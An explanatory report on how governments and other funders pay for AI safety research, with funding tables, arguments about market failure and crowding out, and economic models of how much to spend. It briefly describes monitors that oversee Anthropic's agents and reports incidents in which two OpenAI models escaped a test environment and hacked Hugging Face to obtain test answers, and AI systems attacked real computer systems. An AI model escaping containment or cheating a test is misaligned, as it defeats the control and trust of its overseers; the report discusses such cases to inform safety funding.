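# Government funding for AI safety research, and research centres outside the United States and the European Union

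## What the research is and who pays for it

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system acts against the intent of the people using it. AI companies do much of this work on their own models. Charitable foundations have long paid for much of the rest, at universities and small nonprofit groups. Governments have become involved only recently, mostly since 2023, and are still deciding how much to spend, what to fund, and whether each country needs its own research centre.

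Most of the effort now goes into frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Engineers train such a model on enormous amounts of text and adjust it with feedback, rather than writing the rules it follows. The result is many billions of numbers that together produce its behaviour. There is so much to research because its makers have to find out by experiment what it will do.

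### What researchers study

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train on a stand-in for their intentions, often people's ratings of a model's answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. So one research question is how to reward a model for answers people like without teaching it to flatter them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an alignment team whose job includes keeping future models "helpful, honest, and harmless".

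Interpretability research tries to explain why a model behaves as it does, often by studying its internal workings. For example, a model asked to add two numbers and explain how it got the answer will usually describe carrying the one, as a schoolchild would. That explanation can't show whether the model did carry the one, because it learned from text in which people describe carrying. To find out, a researcher has to trace the calculation through the model's internal numbers and compare it with the explanation.

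Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly in unfamiliar conditions or under deliberate attack. Excellent average performance is a poor guide to it. Programs that play the board game Go better than any human professional can lose to a much weaker opponent that has searched for their weaknesses. Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit group in Berkeley, worked on that attack, and the group concluded from it in the announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that even superhuman systems can have critical vulnerabilities. The next question is whether training a system against known attacks protects it from new ones.

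Controllability is people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. It has become more pressing as companies hand long tasks to AI agents, which act on real computers with little supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company oversees its own agents, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the numbers in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). One monitor checks actions before an agent takes them. In August 2026 it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another monitor reads finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers.

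Those numbers don't include how many dangerous actions got through, which is the figure a safety researcher would most want. Estimating it requires an experiment in which researchers plant bad actions on purpose and count how many the monitor catches.

### The payers

An AI company pays for safety research partly because it needs the results. Customers won't trust an agent that deletes their files, and a model that helps someone build a weapon would cause its maker serious legal and political trouble. Some companies also say they have a larger purpose. The first of the five goals in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that the technical problems of AI safety "are solved". A company's researchers can work on models that no outsider has seen. They tend to favour questions whose answers will help with the next model, and the company decides what to publish.

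Foundations mostly want to lower the risk of a catastrophe, though they differ on how. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, has the fullest public list of them. The table below shows its larger entries.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion | A broad range, including training programmes and career changes |
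| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mainly advises very large donors on where to give |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Human survival, including through limits on AI |
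| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

AI companies would be unlikely to fund some of this work. Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The money also comes from very few funders. Coefficient Giving alone accounted for about 70% of the 2025 total, and its staff find most of their grantees through their own research, although they also take applications. Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals. Grantmakers may never consider a good researcher in a city where none of them has contacts.

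Governments have the most mixed motives of the three. They want to protect the public, to know what an enemy could do with a new model, and to help their own AI industry win. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from a Washington think tank, argues for federal research money largely on the grounds of American leadership, and lists interpretability among the subjects that offer little short-term return to any one company. In a budget based on that reasoning, safety is one item among many, and most of the money goes to making AI more useful or powerful.

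A single laboratory can draw on several of these sources. FAR.AI had about 15 researchers when it announced more than $30 million in commitments for 2025, and it planned to double that staff within a year. It named no government among its principal supporters, which were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a university think tank), and a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. FAR.AI says this mix protects its independence, which seems right up to a point.

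### How a government can pay

The familiar method is the open research grant. An agency publishes a call, researchers send in proposals, a panel of other scientists ranks them, and the winners get money for a few years. Grants are a good way to find ideas that no official would have thought of, and they help pay to train doctoral students, who will later staff the field. But a year can pass between the call and the first payment, and by then the models that the proposal describes may be obsolete. Panels also tend to prefer low-risk projects.

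A government can instead hire a programme manager, give that person a budget and a mission, and let them choose the teams. The US defence research agency DARPA made this model famous. Within months, the manager can put a mathematician and a chip designer on the same problem, drop projects that are failing and move money to those that are working. This suits a goal that is hard to reach but possible to describe. However, the model depends heavily on one person's judgement. If the manager has misunderstood the problem, every team in the programme may be working on the wrong thing.

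An AI safety institute is a public body with its own staff that tests advanced AI models and does or funds safety research. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, or AISI. Such a body can sign confidentiality agreements with companies, test models before release and read classified intelligence, none of which a university group can easily do. It also gives the government people who understand the technology and can advise ministers at short notice. But it has to compete for staff with companies that pay several times a civil servant's salary, and it answers to politicians whose priorities change. In 2025 both the British institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), dropped the word "safety" from their names.

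Governments can support research in kind by providing access to compute, the computing power needed to train, run or study AI models. Many experiments on large models need more compute than a university can afford. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, with most of it in use outside the leading developers. A government can buy time on cloud machines or build a public supercomputer and share out the hours, though chips age quickly. Free hours help only researchers who already have a project and a salary, and they don't include permission to look inside a company's private model.

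With a prize, unlike most funding, the government pays only after someone succeeds. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a stretch of the Mojave Desert. No entrant finished, so DARPA kept the money, and a year later five vehicles completed a new course. A prize can attract people who would never apply for a grant, but it needs a test of success that everyone can recognise, and competitors must fund their own work until they pass it. Breaking a particular safeguard is therefore a good goal for a contest, but showing that a model will never deceive its users is not, at least until somebody works out what would count as showing it.

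### How much money there is

According to CSIS, the US federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal 2025, and only a small part of that went to safety. In 2021, a national commission on AI and security had urged the government to raise this spending to $16 billion by fiscal 2025 and $32 billion by fiscal 2026.

Private investment is much larger than federal funding. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $344.7 billion into AI companies worldwide, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In the United States, that is about $87 of private investment for every federal dollar. The two amounts are not directly comparable, however. The private figure covers financing rounds for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million, and those companies spend the money on data centres, salaries and marketing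 as well as research. It also omits what established firms spend from their own revenue; Google alone reported more than $150 billion of capital spending in 2025. For China, the private figure excludes state investment funds, which had put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms by 2023.

Private AI funding worldwide came to about $488 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $211 billion in all of 2025, according to figures from the data company Crunchbase collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. The second-quarter figure is partly an estimate.

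The United Kingdom lies outside both the United States and the European Union, and statisticians don't agree on where to put it. Stanford HAI includes it in Europe when counting public money, and it accounts for $1.6 billion of Europe's roughly $3.7 billion in government AI contracts between 2013 and 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the UK separately from the EU and finds that British AI firms received $13.8 billion of venture capital in 2025. Stanford HAI puts all private AI investment in Britain that year at $5.9 billion. Venture capital is only one part of private investment, so the OECD's figure should be the smaller one, but it is more than double Stanford HAI's. Safety research is far harder to define than ordinary business deals, so nobody should expect precise figures for it when two serious counts of those deals differ this much.

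There is no full count of worldwide spending on AI safety research. The closest estimate is the sum of the entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which is around $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. The 2025 sum is about $1.60 for every $1,000 of private AI investment.

The sum is too high in some ways and too low in others. It includes money for training courses, career changes and policy advocacy, so the amount spent on research is smaller, but the bulletin does not give that figure. It also counts some money twice, once when a large foundation gives to a small fund and again when the small fund passes it on. But the 2025 entry for Coefficient Giving covers only the grants it made public. The 2026 forecast is even less reliable, since a third of it rests on two extrapolations: double the amount Longview had moved by June, and a guess at how much of the $1 billion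 the OpenAI Foundation plans for all its causes will go to AI safety.

The bulletin leaves out governments and companies, and company spending is the largest gap. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it devoted to AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers one week at one company and comes without a dollar total. According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share may understate the effort. Still, if a company spent $10 billion a year on research compute, 6% of that would be $600 million, more than all the listed foundations gave in 2025.

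Even if every company opened its accounts, the total would depend on what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. This is usually called capability spillover, the extent to which safety research also makes AI systems more powerful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define the boundary for a proposed limit on the compute that companies use to improve their models. They concluded that it is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and chose to count doubtful cases as capability work, so that companies could not escape the limit by relabelling. A company describing its own safety budget has an incentive to count the same cases as safety work. Depending on the rule used and on what companies really spend, the worldwide total for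 2026 could be under $2 billion or several times that.

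## The case for public money and the objections to it

Companies and foundations already pay for a good deal of safety research, so the case for public money has to rest on the research they leave out. It starts from the economic idea of public goods. These are things, such as street lighting, that many people can use without using them up and that are hard to withhold from anyone who hasn't paid. Markets supply too little of them because whoever pays for them gets only a fraction of the benefit.

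### What companies leave undone

Suppose a reliable test for whether a model is lying would cost $50 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of five AI companies. The test would be worth $100 million to them together, so the work is worth doing. But a company that developed it alone would lose $30 million. If it published the result, its four rivals would get the test for free, and if it kept the test secret, their models would go unchecked. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds both a large upfront cost and benefits that go to others in the safety research of the leading AI companies. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, an appeal to the US Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), likewise calls the science of reliable AI "a collective good".

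Companies would still have a strong reason to fund safety research if they had to pay for every accident, but often they don't. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of a real person, and the victim bears the harm. A court can sometimes make the developer pay compensation, but a company can't pay more than it owns, a limit lawyers describe as being "judgment-proof". Beyond that limit, a bigger disaster costs the company nothing extra, so the incentive is weakest for the largest harms.

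Competition can also discourage safety work, because a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Industry insiders interviewed for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) said the race between companies may be impossible to reconcile with safety. That seems too sweeping, because competition sometimes increases investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an industry in which one company supplies a language model and several others build competing products on it. The product makers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may invest too little because it doesn't collect the full value of its safety work. If this analysis is right, public money should go to research on the underlying language models more than to making particular products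 safer.

Companies already pay for a lot of safety work themselves. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects them to fix failures that hurt their sales, such as chatbots that treat customers badly or self-driving cars that crash. Companies also test their models for dangerous abilities and monitor their own agents, as Anthropic does on a huge scale. None of this obviously needs a subsidy. Kraprayoon expects gaps in costly basic research on the unexpected abilities of new models, in defences against attacks by foreign states, and in work on accidents that arise when many agents interact and nobody knows who is liable. DARPA has also said that companies neglect some problems.

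Anthropic's interpretability team provides the best evidence on how far ahead companies look. The team previously mainly aimed to fully understand how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic research (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems the team can work on directly and measure its progress on.

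Lindsey's reasons are about safety rather than sales, so this isn't quite the market failure that the argument predicts. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output will miss more. The team has also had to investigate incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, did things their makers didn't want, such as attacking real computer systems. This urgent work has displaced slower research. The cause may hardly matter to a government, since the slower research needs a new sponsor either way, but its quality should matter. The people who know that research best have partly moved to other work. A ministry that took it over would be betting that they were wrong to move, or at least that their reasons don't apply to a university.

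The last argument for public money concerns publication. A developer can have an incentive to understate what its model can do in order to meet a regulatory standard (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*). An outside researcher has no such incentive. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test. One of the investigators was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Outsiders can therefore do this work with foundation money, but they still need the company to give them access, which a research grant doesn't provide.

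### What 53 experts would fund

Even someone who accepts these arguments needs to know which research to fund. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate possible research areas, and 53 did so. About half of the respondents who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

The list had 105 areas in 20 categories. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average ratings on the two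 statements, for a maximum score of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
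| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and a model's awareness of its situation | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 74 | Theory of networks with far more parameters than they seem to need | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Theory of the hidden preferences of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
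| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training searches for a solution | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

Practical testing and monitoring ranked highest and general theory lowest. The exact order means very little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have fallen to third if one of them had chosen 4 instead of 5. The result for monitoring agents is more reliable, with nine ratings for each statement and little disagreement. The survey provides no useful results on fairness, privacy, ethics or accountability, because too few people rated any area in those categories.

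The results do not fit the market-failure argument very well. Companies already do much of the work in the highest-ranked areas, though O'Brien and colleagues think testing for dangerous abilities is still underfunded relative to its importance. Analysis of a network's features and circuits, the area closest to Anthropic's old interpretability programme, ranked 60th and drew some of the strongest disagreement in the survey. But the survey asked what $10 million could do in two years, which is bound to put slow research at a disadvantage.

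Governments may find it more useful to look at the areas that scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and securing the supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00. Both are big engineering jobs, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments are unusually able to pay for them. Kraprayoon names some of the same security problems as ones the market will neglect, but Kraprayoon also worked on the survey, so this isn't independent confirmation.

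Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area as both important and tractable. This is unsurprising, since most researchers will say that $10 million would help a field they chose because they know it.

### The companies should pay

Some objections to public funding are, if correct, reasons to reject it entirely, while others concern how to provide it. The objection that AI companies should pay for the research because they create the risk is mostly of the second kind.

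One way to make them pay is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to other people. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a version in which a broker would match AI developers that want to share data or compute, charge a fee on each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. The fee would equal the extra damage expected because the deal speeds up AI development. If a deal raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 100,000, the fee would be $10 million. Joining would be voluntary, and developers would have a reason to join if the fee was lower than both the gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves.

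The obvious problem is that nobody knows the one-in-100,000 figure. A conventional levy on revenue or compute would be cruder but much easier to collect, and it would also apply to companies that don't want to cooperate.

Another possibility is to require companies to do the research in-house. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where extra compute for safety should come from. In the paper's main simulation, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Also taking some from capability research improves the result by no more than one percentage point. These figures illustrate a set of assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show that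 a requirement placed on companies can leave customers with worse service.

Trout proposes requiring the major developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which is a reason for some caution, but the proposal addresses the problem in the $50 million example fairly well. An insurer that covered all five companies would benefit from a lie test whichever of them used it, so it would have a reason to pay for one.

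Even if the companies pay, somebody outside them still needs to choose the research and publish it. A levy that a public agency spends is still public money. If companies had to spend the money in-house instead, they would choose the projects themselves and be tempted to relabel ordinary product work as safety. The objection is a good reason to prefer a levy to general taxation, but a government need not wait for the levy, because it can award grants while its parliament is still debating it.

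### Public money replaces private money

A more serious worry is that public money could crowd out private money. If every public dollar led a company or foundation to spend one dollar less, the government would be paying for research that would have happened anyway, and the case for public funding would fail however the funding was designed.

ARI replies that grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. That is encouraging, but drug companies can patent and sell what they build on public research, so public money attracts private money. A company gets no comparable reward for explaining why a rival's model gives deceptive answers. However, where companies spend little to start with, government funding has little private investment to crowd out.

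So the risk depends on what the government funds. Kraprayoon suggests a consortium in which companies would supply access to models and computing credits. In return, they would get government-funded researchers "working on their deployment challenges" and keep full commercial rights. A company would probably pay for much of that work itself. Public money would replace much less company spending if the same researchers studied accidents involving agents from different companies.

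Foundations raise a different problem because they may soon have far more money. Stan reported in September 2026 that $40 billion a year in future giving depended on two stock-market listings by AI companies. That is more than twenty times what the funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected to give in 2026. If anything close to that amount arrives, the case for public money can't rest on a shortage of money.

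Private funding might not arrive, or might not last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the big private funders are heavily exposed to AI company valuations and asks how likely those valuations are to fall by about 80% within two years. One commenter would have put the chance above 10%. Another wondered whether a crash would matter, since research money might be worth much less in a world where AI had stalled, but it would still matter to a doctoral student halfway through a project. It is also uncomfortable for the field's independent critics to depend on the share prices of the companies they criticise. Public funding has risks too, but they are political rather than tied to those share prices.

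### Governments are too slow

O'Brien and colleagues consulted experts about their list of areas in the autumn of 2024 and published the results the following May. By then, they wrote, new kinds of model had already raised problems that the list didn't cover. An agency that takes a year to approve a grant has little chance of keeping up if a small research team can't.

Kraprayoon responds by proposing faster methods. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research across American universities, already has two programmes for small, quick grants. According to Kraprayoon, more than 10% of the projects in an earlier programme of this kind were tied to "transformative" results. There is no matching figure for ordinary grants, so this shows that quick grants can work, but not that they work better than ordinary ones. Kraprayoon would also hire researchers for fixed terms to award such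 grants, as part of a fellowship programme costing around $40 million a year.

Not all safety research needs fast funding. A test of this month's model will be of little use next year, so a government that can't fund it in time should leave it to someone else or give a standing budget to an institute that can start immediately. But securing a data centre against a foreign intelligence service takes years whoever does it. Two company interpretability teams changed direction within about a year, and although their reasons may well have been good, a funder that changes its priorities slowly has some value in such a field. The slowness of government funding is a strong objection to putting everything into conventional grants, but not to public funding in general.

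### Safety research can make AI more powerful

Public money for safety research could bring forward the danger it is meant to reduce if the research also speeds up AI development. One respondent to O'Brien and colleagues' survey had this worry about the top-ranked research area, forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow. Being able to predict what a larger model will do also makes it easier to build one.

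The best-known attempt to measure capability spillover is *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues. It takes the scores of many models on many standard tests and uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the single scale that accounts for as much as possible of the difference between the models. This scale serves as a measure of general capability, and the paper calculates how closely scores on safety tests follow it. If more capable models nearly always do better on a safety test, a rising score may be only a by-product of ordinary progress. A test whose scores move independently of the scale is measuring something other than general capability.

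Kapelko uses this correlation, written ρ, to work out when a safety fund helps. In the model, developers race to release a powerful system, and because the first one takes most of the prize, they may release it even when the expected damage outweighs the gain. The fund tries to build up enough safety knowledge before the leading developer gets that far. But only part of its money goes into safety. A share ρ leaks into capability and makes the leader faster. In the simpler version of the model, the fund can win only if

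ρ < τΓα / (τΓα + Lκ)

Here τ is the time developers spend on safety research before release, and Γ measures how far the leader still is from rushing ahead. Each dollar buys an amount α of safety learning, and each leaked dollar speeds up capability by κ. L is the amount of safety knowledge still needed, which grows with the damage a failure would do. If τΓα and Lκ are equal, the limit is one half. If κ then doubles, the limit drops to a third.

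No budget is enough if ρ is above the limit, and if ρ is below it, the budget must reach a minimum that rises as ρ gets closer to the limit. In a stricter version of the model, which accounts for safety knowledge building up over time, a budget can also be too large whenever ρ is above zero. Once the budget is very large, quadrupling it halves the time needed to make AI safe but cuts the time available to about a quarter.

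This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured α or κ for a real research programme. Using ρ to screen grants would also be a large extrapolation, because Ren and colleagues' method uses the test scores of existing models, while a grant proposal describes work not yet done. Kapelko admits that some spillover is unavoidable and that interpretability research is especially hard to classify, but argues that even rough screening would improve on present practice, in which funders mostly don't measure spillover.

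A spillover above the limit would be a reason for any funder, public or private, to stop paying for that kind of safety research, while a smaller one is a reason to choose projects carefully. Gan reaches a related result with a different model, in which fixing safety's share of compute in advance has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. The market-failure argument favours many of the projects with little spillover, because companies will already pay for research that makes a model more useful. A government that looks for work with no commercial value will therefore avoid some of the spillover without having to calculate ρ.

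### Alignment may be the wrong target

The most radical objection is that a large part of this research can't succeed. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that people's values conflict and keep changing, partly under the influence of AI itself, so there is no fixed target for a system to be aligned with. Even with a fixed target, nobody could be certain that a system would always meet it. For simple kinds of neural network, checking an alignment property over every possible input quickly becomes unmanageable as the network grows, and for systems able to run any computation, no general procedure can do it. Perfectly aligned systems could also do serious harm in combination, much as sensible drivers produce traffic jams.

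The mathematics weakens the case for funding less than it seems to, because it rules out only a method that would certify every system in every situation, and engineers rarely have such a method in any field. Großmann accepts that narrow goals are achievable under restricted conditions and still calls alignment "an important form of risk control", to be used alongside political and institutional measures. That supports spending some of the money elsewhere, for example on the institutions that will have to cope when a system fails, but it doesn't support spending nothing on alignment.

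Safety research also includes monitoring, security and testing, which are most valuable when alignment has failed or nobody can verify it. Großmann's point about groups of systems is a subject for research too, and O'Brien and colleagues' respondents put every area they rated under interactions between AI agents in the top 30. The objection counts against a public programme devoted entirely to alignment, especially one that promised to solve it permanently. If some kinds of AI system can't be made safe enough to use, that would be among the most valuable things a government could find out, and a company selling such a system would have a conflict of interest in funding the study.

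## How much governments should spend

Published figures for how much governments should spend on AI safety research differ enormously. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, has proposed about $300 million a year for the United States. One economist's model of the same country gives an average of about 8% of GDP, or $2.5 trillion a year, which is more than 8,000 times as much. Part of the gap arises because the two sums would buy different things. Much of the rest depends on how much safety each dollar would buy, which nobody knows.

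### What a 1% risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins by comparing the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mainly by cutting back their normal activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of AI's risk to humanity's existence was higher, at 5% or 10% depending on the question.

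To turn a risk into a budget, Jones needs a dollar value for a life. US agencies use about $10 million when deciding, for example, whether a road safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year.

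That would be the right budget only if the money removed the whole risk, so the model adds the effectiveness of spending. A typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk, which arrives once, at the end of a period of several years. In the best division, one more dollar does equal good on either side. Jones writes this condition as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

- s is the share of income, or of GDP, that goes to reducing the risk, and 1 − s is the share left for consumption.
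- η is the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ is the probability of extinction at that level of spending.
- v is the value of a person's remaining life relative to a year's consumption. In full it is βV / (u′(c)c). V is the wellbeing a survivor can expect in future, β discounts it for coming later, c is consumption now, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption.

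For a rough estimate, Jones takes η to be at least 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The risk δ is set at 1%. Average consumption was about $56,000 a year in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8% for s / (1 − s), and s is almost the same when the numbers are this small. In the United States, 1.8% of GDP is around $560 billion a year.

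### The full model

In reality η changes with the amount spent, because the first projects usually do the most good. The full model therefore uses a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, x is the amount spent, and φ is the fraction of the risk that money can remove. The number α determines how quickly spending reduces the risk. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger arrives after ten years.

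With those numbers, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time alters that amount greatly.

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
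| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2% and a value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and somewhere in between in fewer than 2%.

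In the model, the best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. This happens roughly when ξ × T × W is below 1, where ξ is the effectiveness of spending, T is the number of years, and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1%.

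These detailed figures come from a March 2025 draft. In the abstract of the later published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones gave an average of slightly over 8%, with zero in about a third of cases.

### What the answer depends on

The answer from the rough calculation is proportional to η. If η is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the answer falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year. In the full model, η is much higher than 0.01. It is 0.275 at the baseline solution and ranges from 0.058 to 0.70 in the variations. This is why the full model's answer is so much larger, even though its remaining risk and value of life are both smaller.

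Nobody has measured η, because that would require observing how the risk of extinction changes with spending, and there is no way to observe that risk. Expert opinion doesn't provide an estimate either. The researchers surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues thought that $10 million would bring measurable progress in many areas, but that progress might change the chance of a catastrophe a lot or very little.

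The draft also seems to contain an arithmetic mistake. Its model compares the value of a lifetime with spending that lasts ten years, but counts the cost of only one year. In the introduction, Jones does divide by the number of years, which is how $100,000 a person becomes 5% of GDP a year. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. At $10 million a life, that would be a fair price for avoiding a 1.3% chance of death, but the total risk in the baseline case is only 1%, and the spending removes a third of it.

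Counting all ten years makes v ten times smaller. The rough sum then gives 0.18% of GDP even with η at 0.01, and the full model's baseline answer becomes zero. As a check, only half of a 1% risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that, or 0.25 percentage points. That reduction is worth $25,000 a person but costs $85,000. Spending becomes worthwhile again when the initial risk passes about 2.4%, and at 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, the best share of GDP to spend is about 8%. Jones's conclusion therefore still holds for anyone who shares the surveyed researchers' view of the danger, but at a 1% risk it holds only if spending reduces risk more effectively than the baseline assumes.

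Early spending may well reduce risk more than Jones's curve implies. On that curve, the first $310 billion would remove less than 1% of the removable risk, which is very pessimistic if a modest research programme could find, say, a reliable way to detect deception in a model. The curve doesn't allow for the possibility that a few cheap projects provide much of the benefit. A small budget could therefore be an excellent investment even where optimal spending in the corrected model is zero.

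Jones's model also counts everything that people might give up to reduce the risk, including research, slower deployment, guarded data centres, inspectors and preparations for an engineered pandemic. It gives no separate figure for research. Most of the 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid-19 was lost economic activity, which did not appear in any science budget. Similarly, Gan measures the burden of safety compute by the services that an AI company's customers lose.

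A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, presents Jones's result as an estimate of what the United States should spend on AI safety, and its title implies that spending should be more than a thousand times higher. Because Jones's result also covers other measures, the comparison is valid only if current spending on those measures is counted too. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also find, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, that even unlikely catastrophes justify very large spending on safety and alignment research. But in some of their scenarios people would prefer not to develop the most powerful AI at all, which would mostly mean forgoing its benefits rather than spending money.

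### Starting from a budget instead

Break-even analysis calculates how much good a given budget would have to do to cover its cost, so the analyst doesn't need to know how well the money works. For example, if a life is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme breaks even by saving 1,000 lives. Among about 340 million Americans, that means lowering each person's chance of dying by one in 340,000. If AI poses a 1% risk of death to everyone, the programme would have to remove one part in 3,400 of that risk.

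| Budget | Deaths it must prevent, on average | Part of a 1% risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion (a third of one year's US non-defence AI research) | 110 | 1 in 31,000 |
| $1.5 billion (the main New Lines proposal, over five years) | 150 | 1 in 23,000 |
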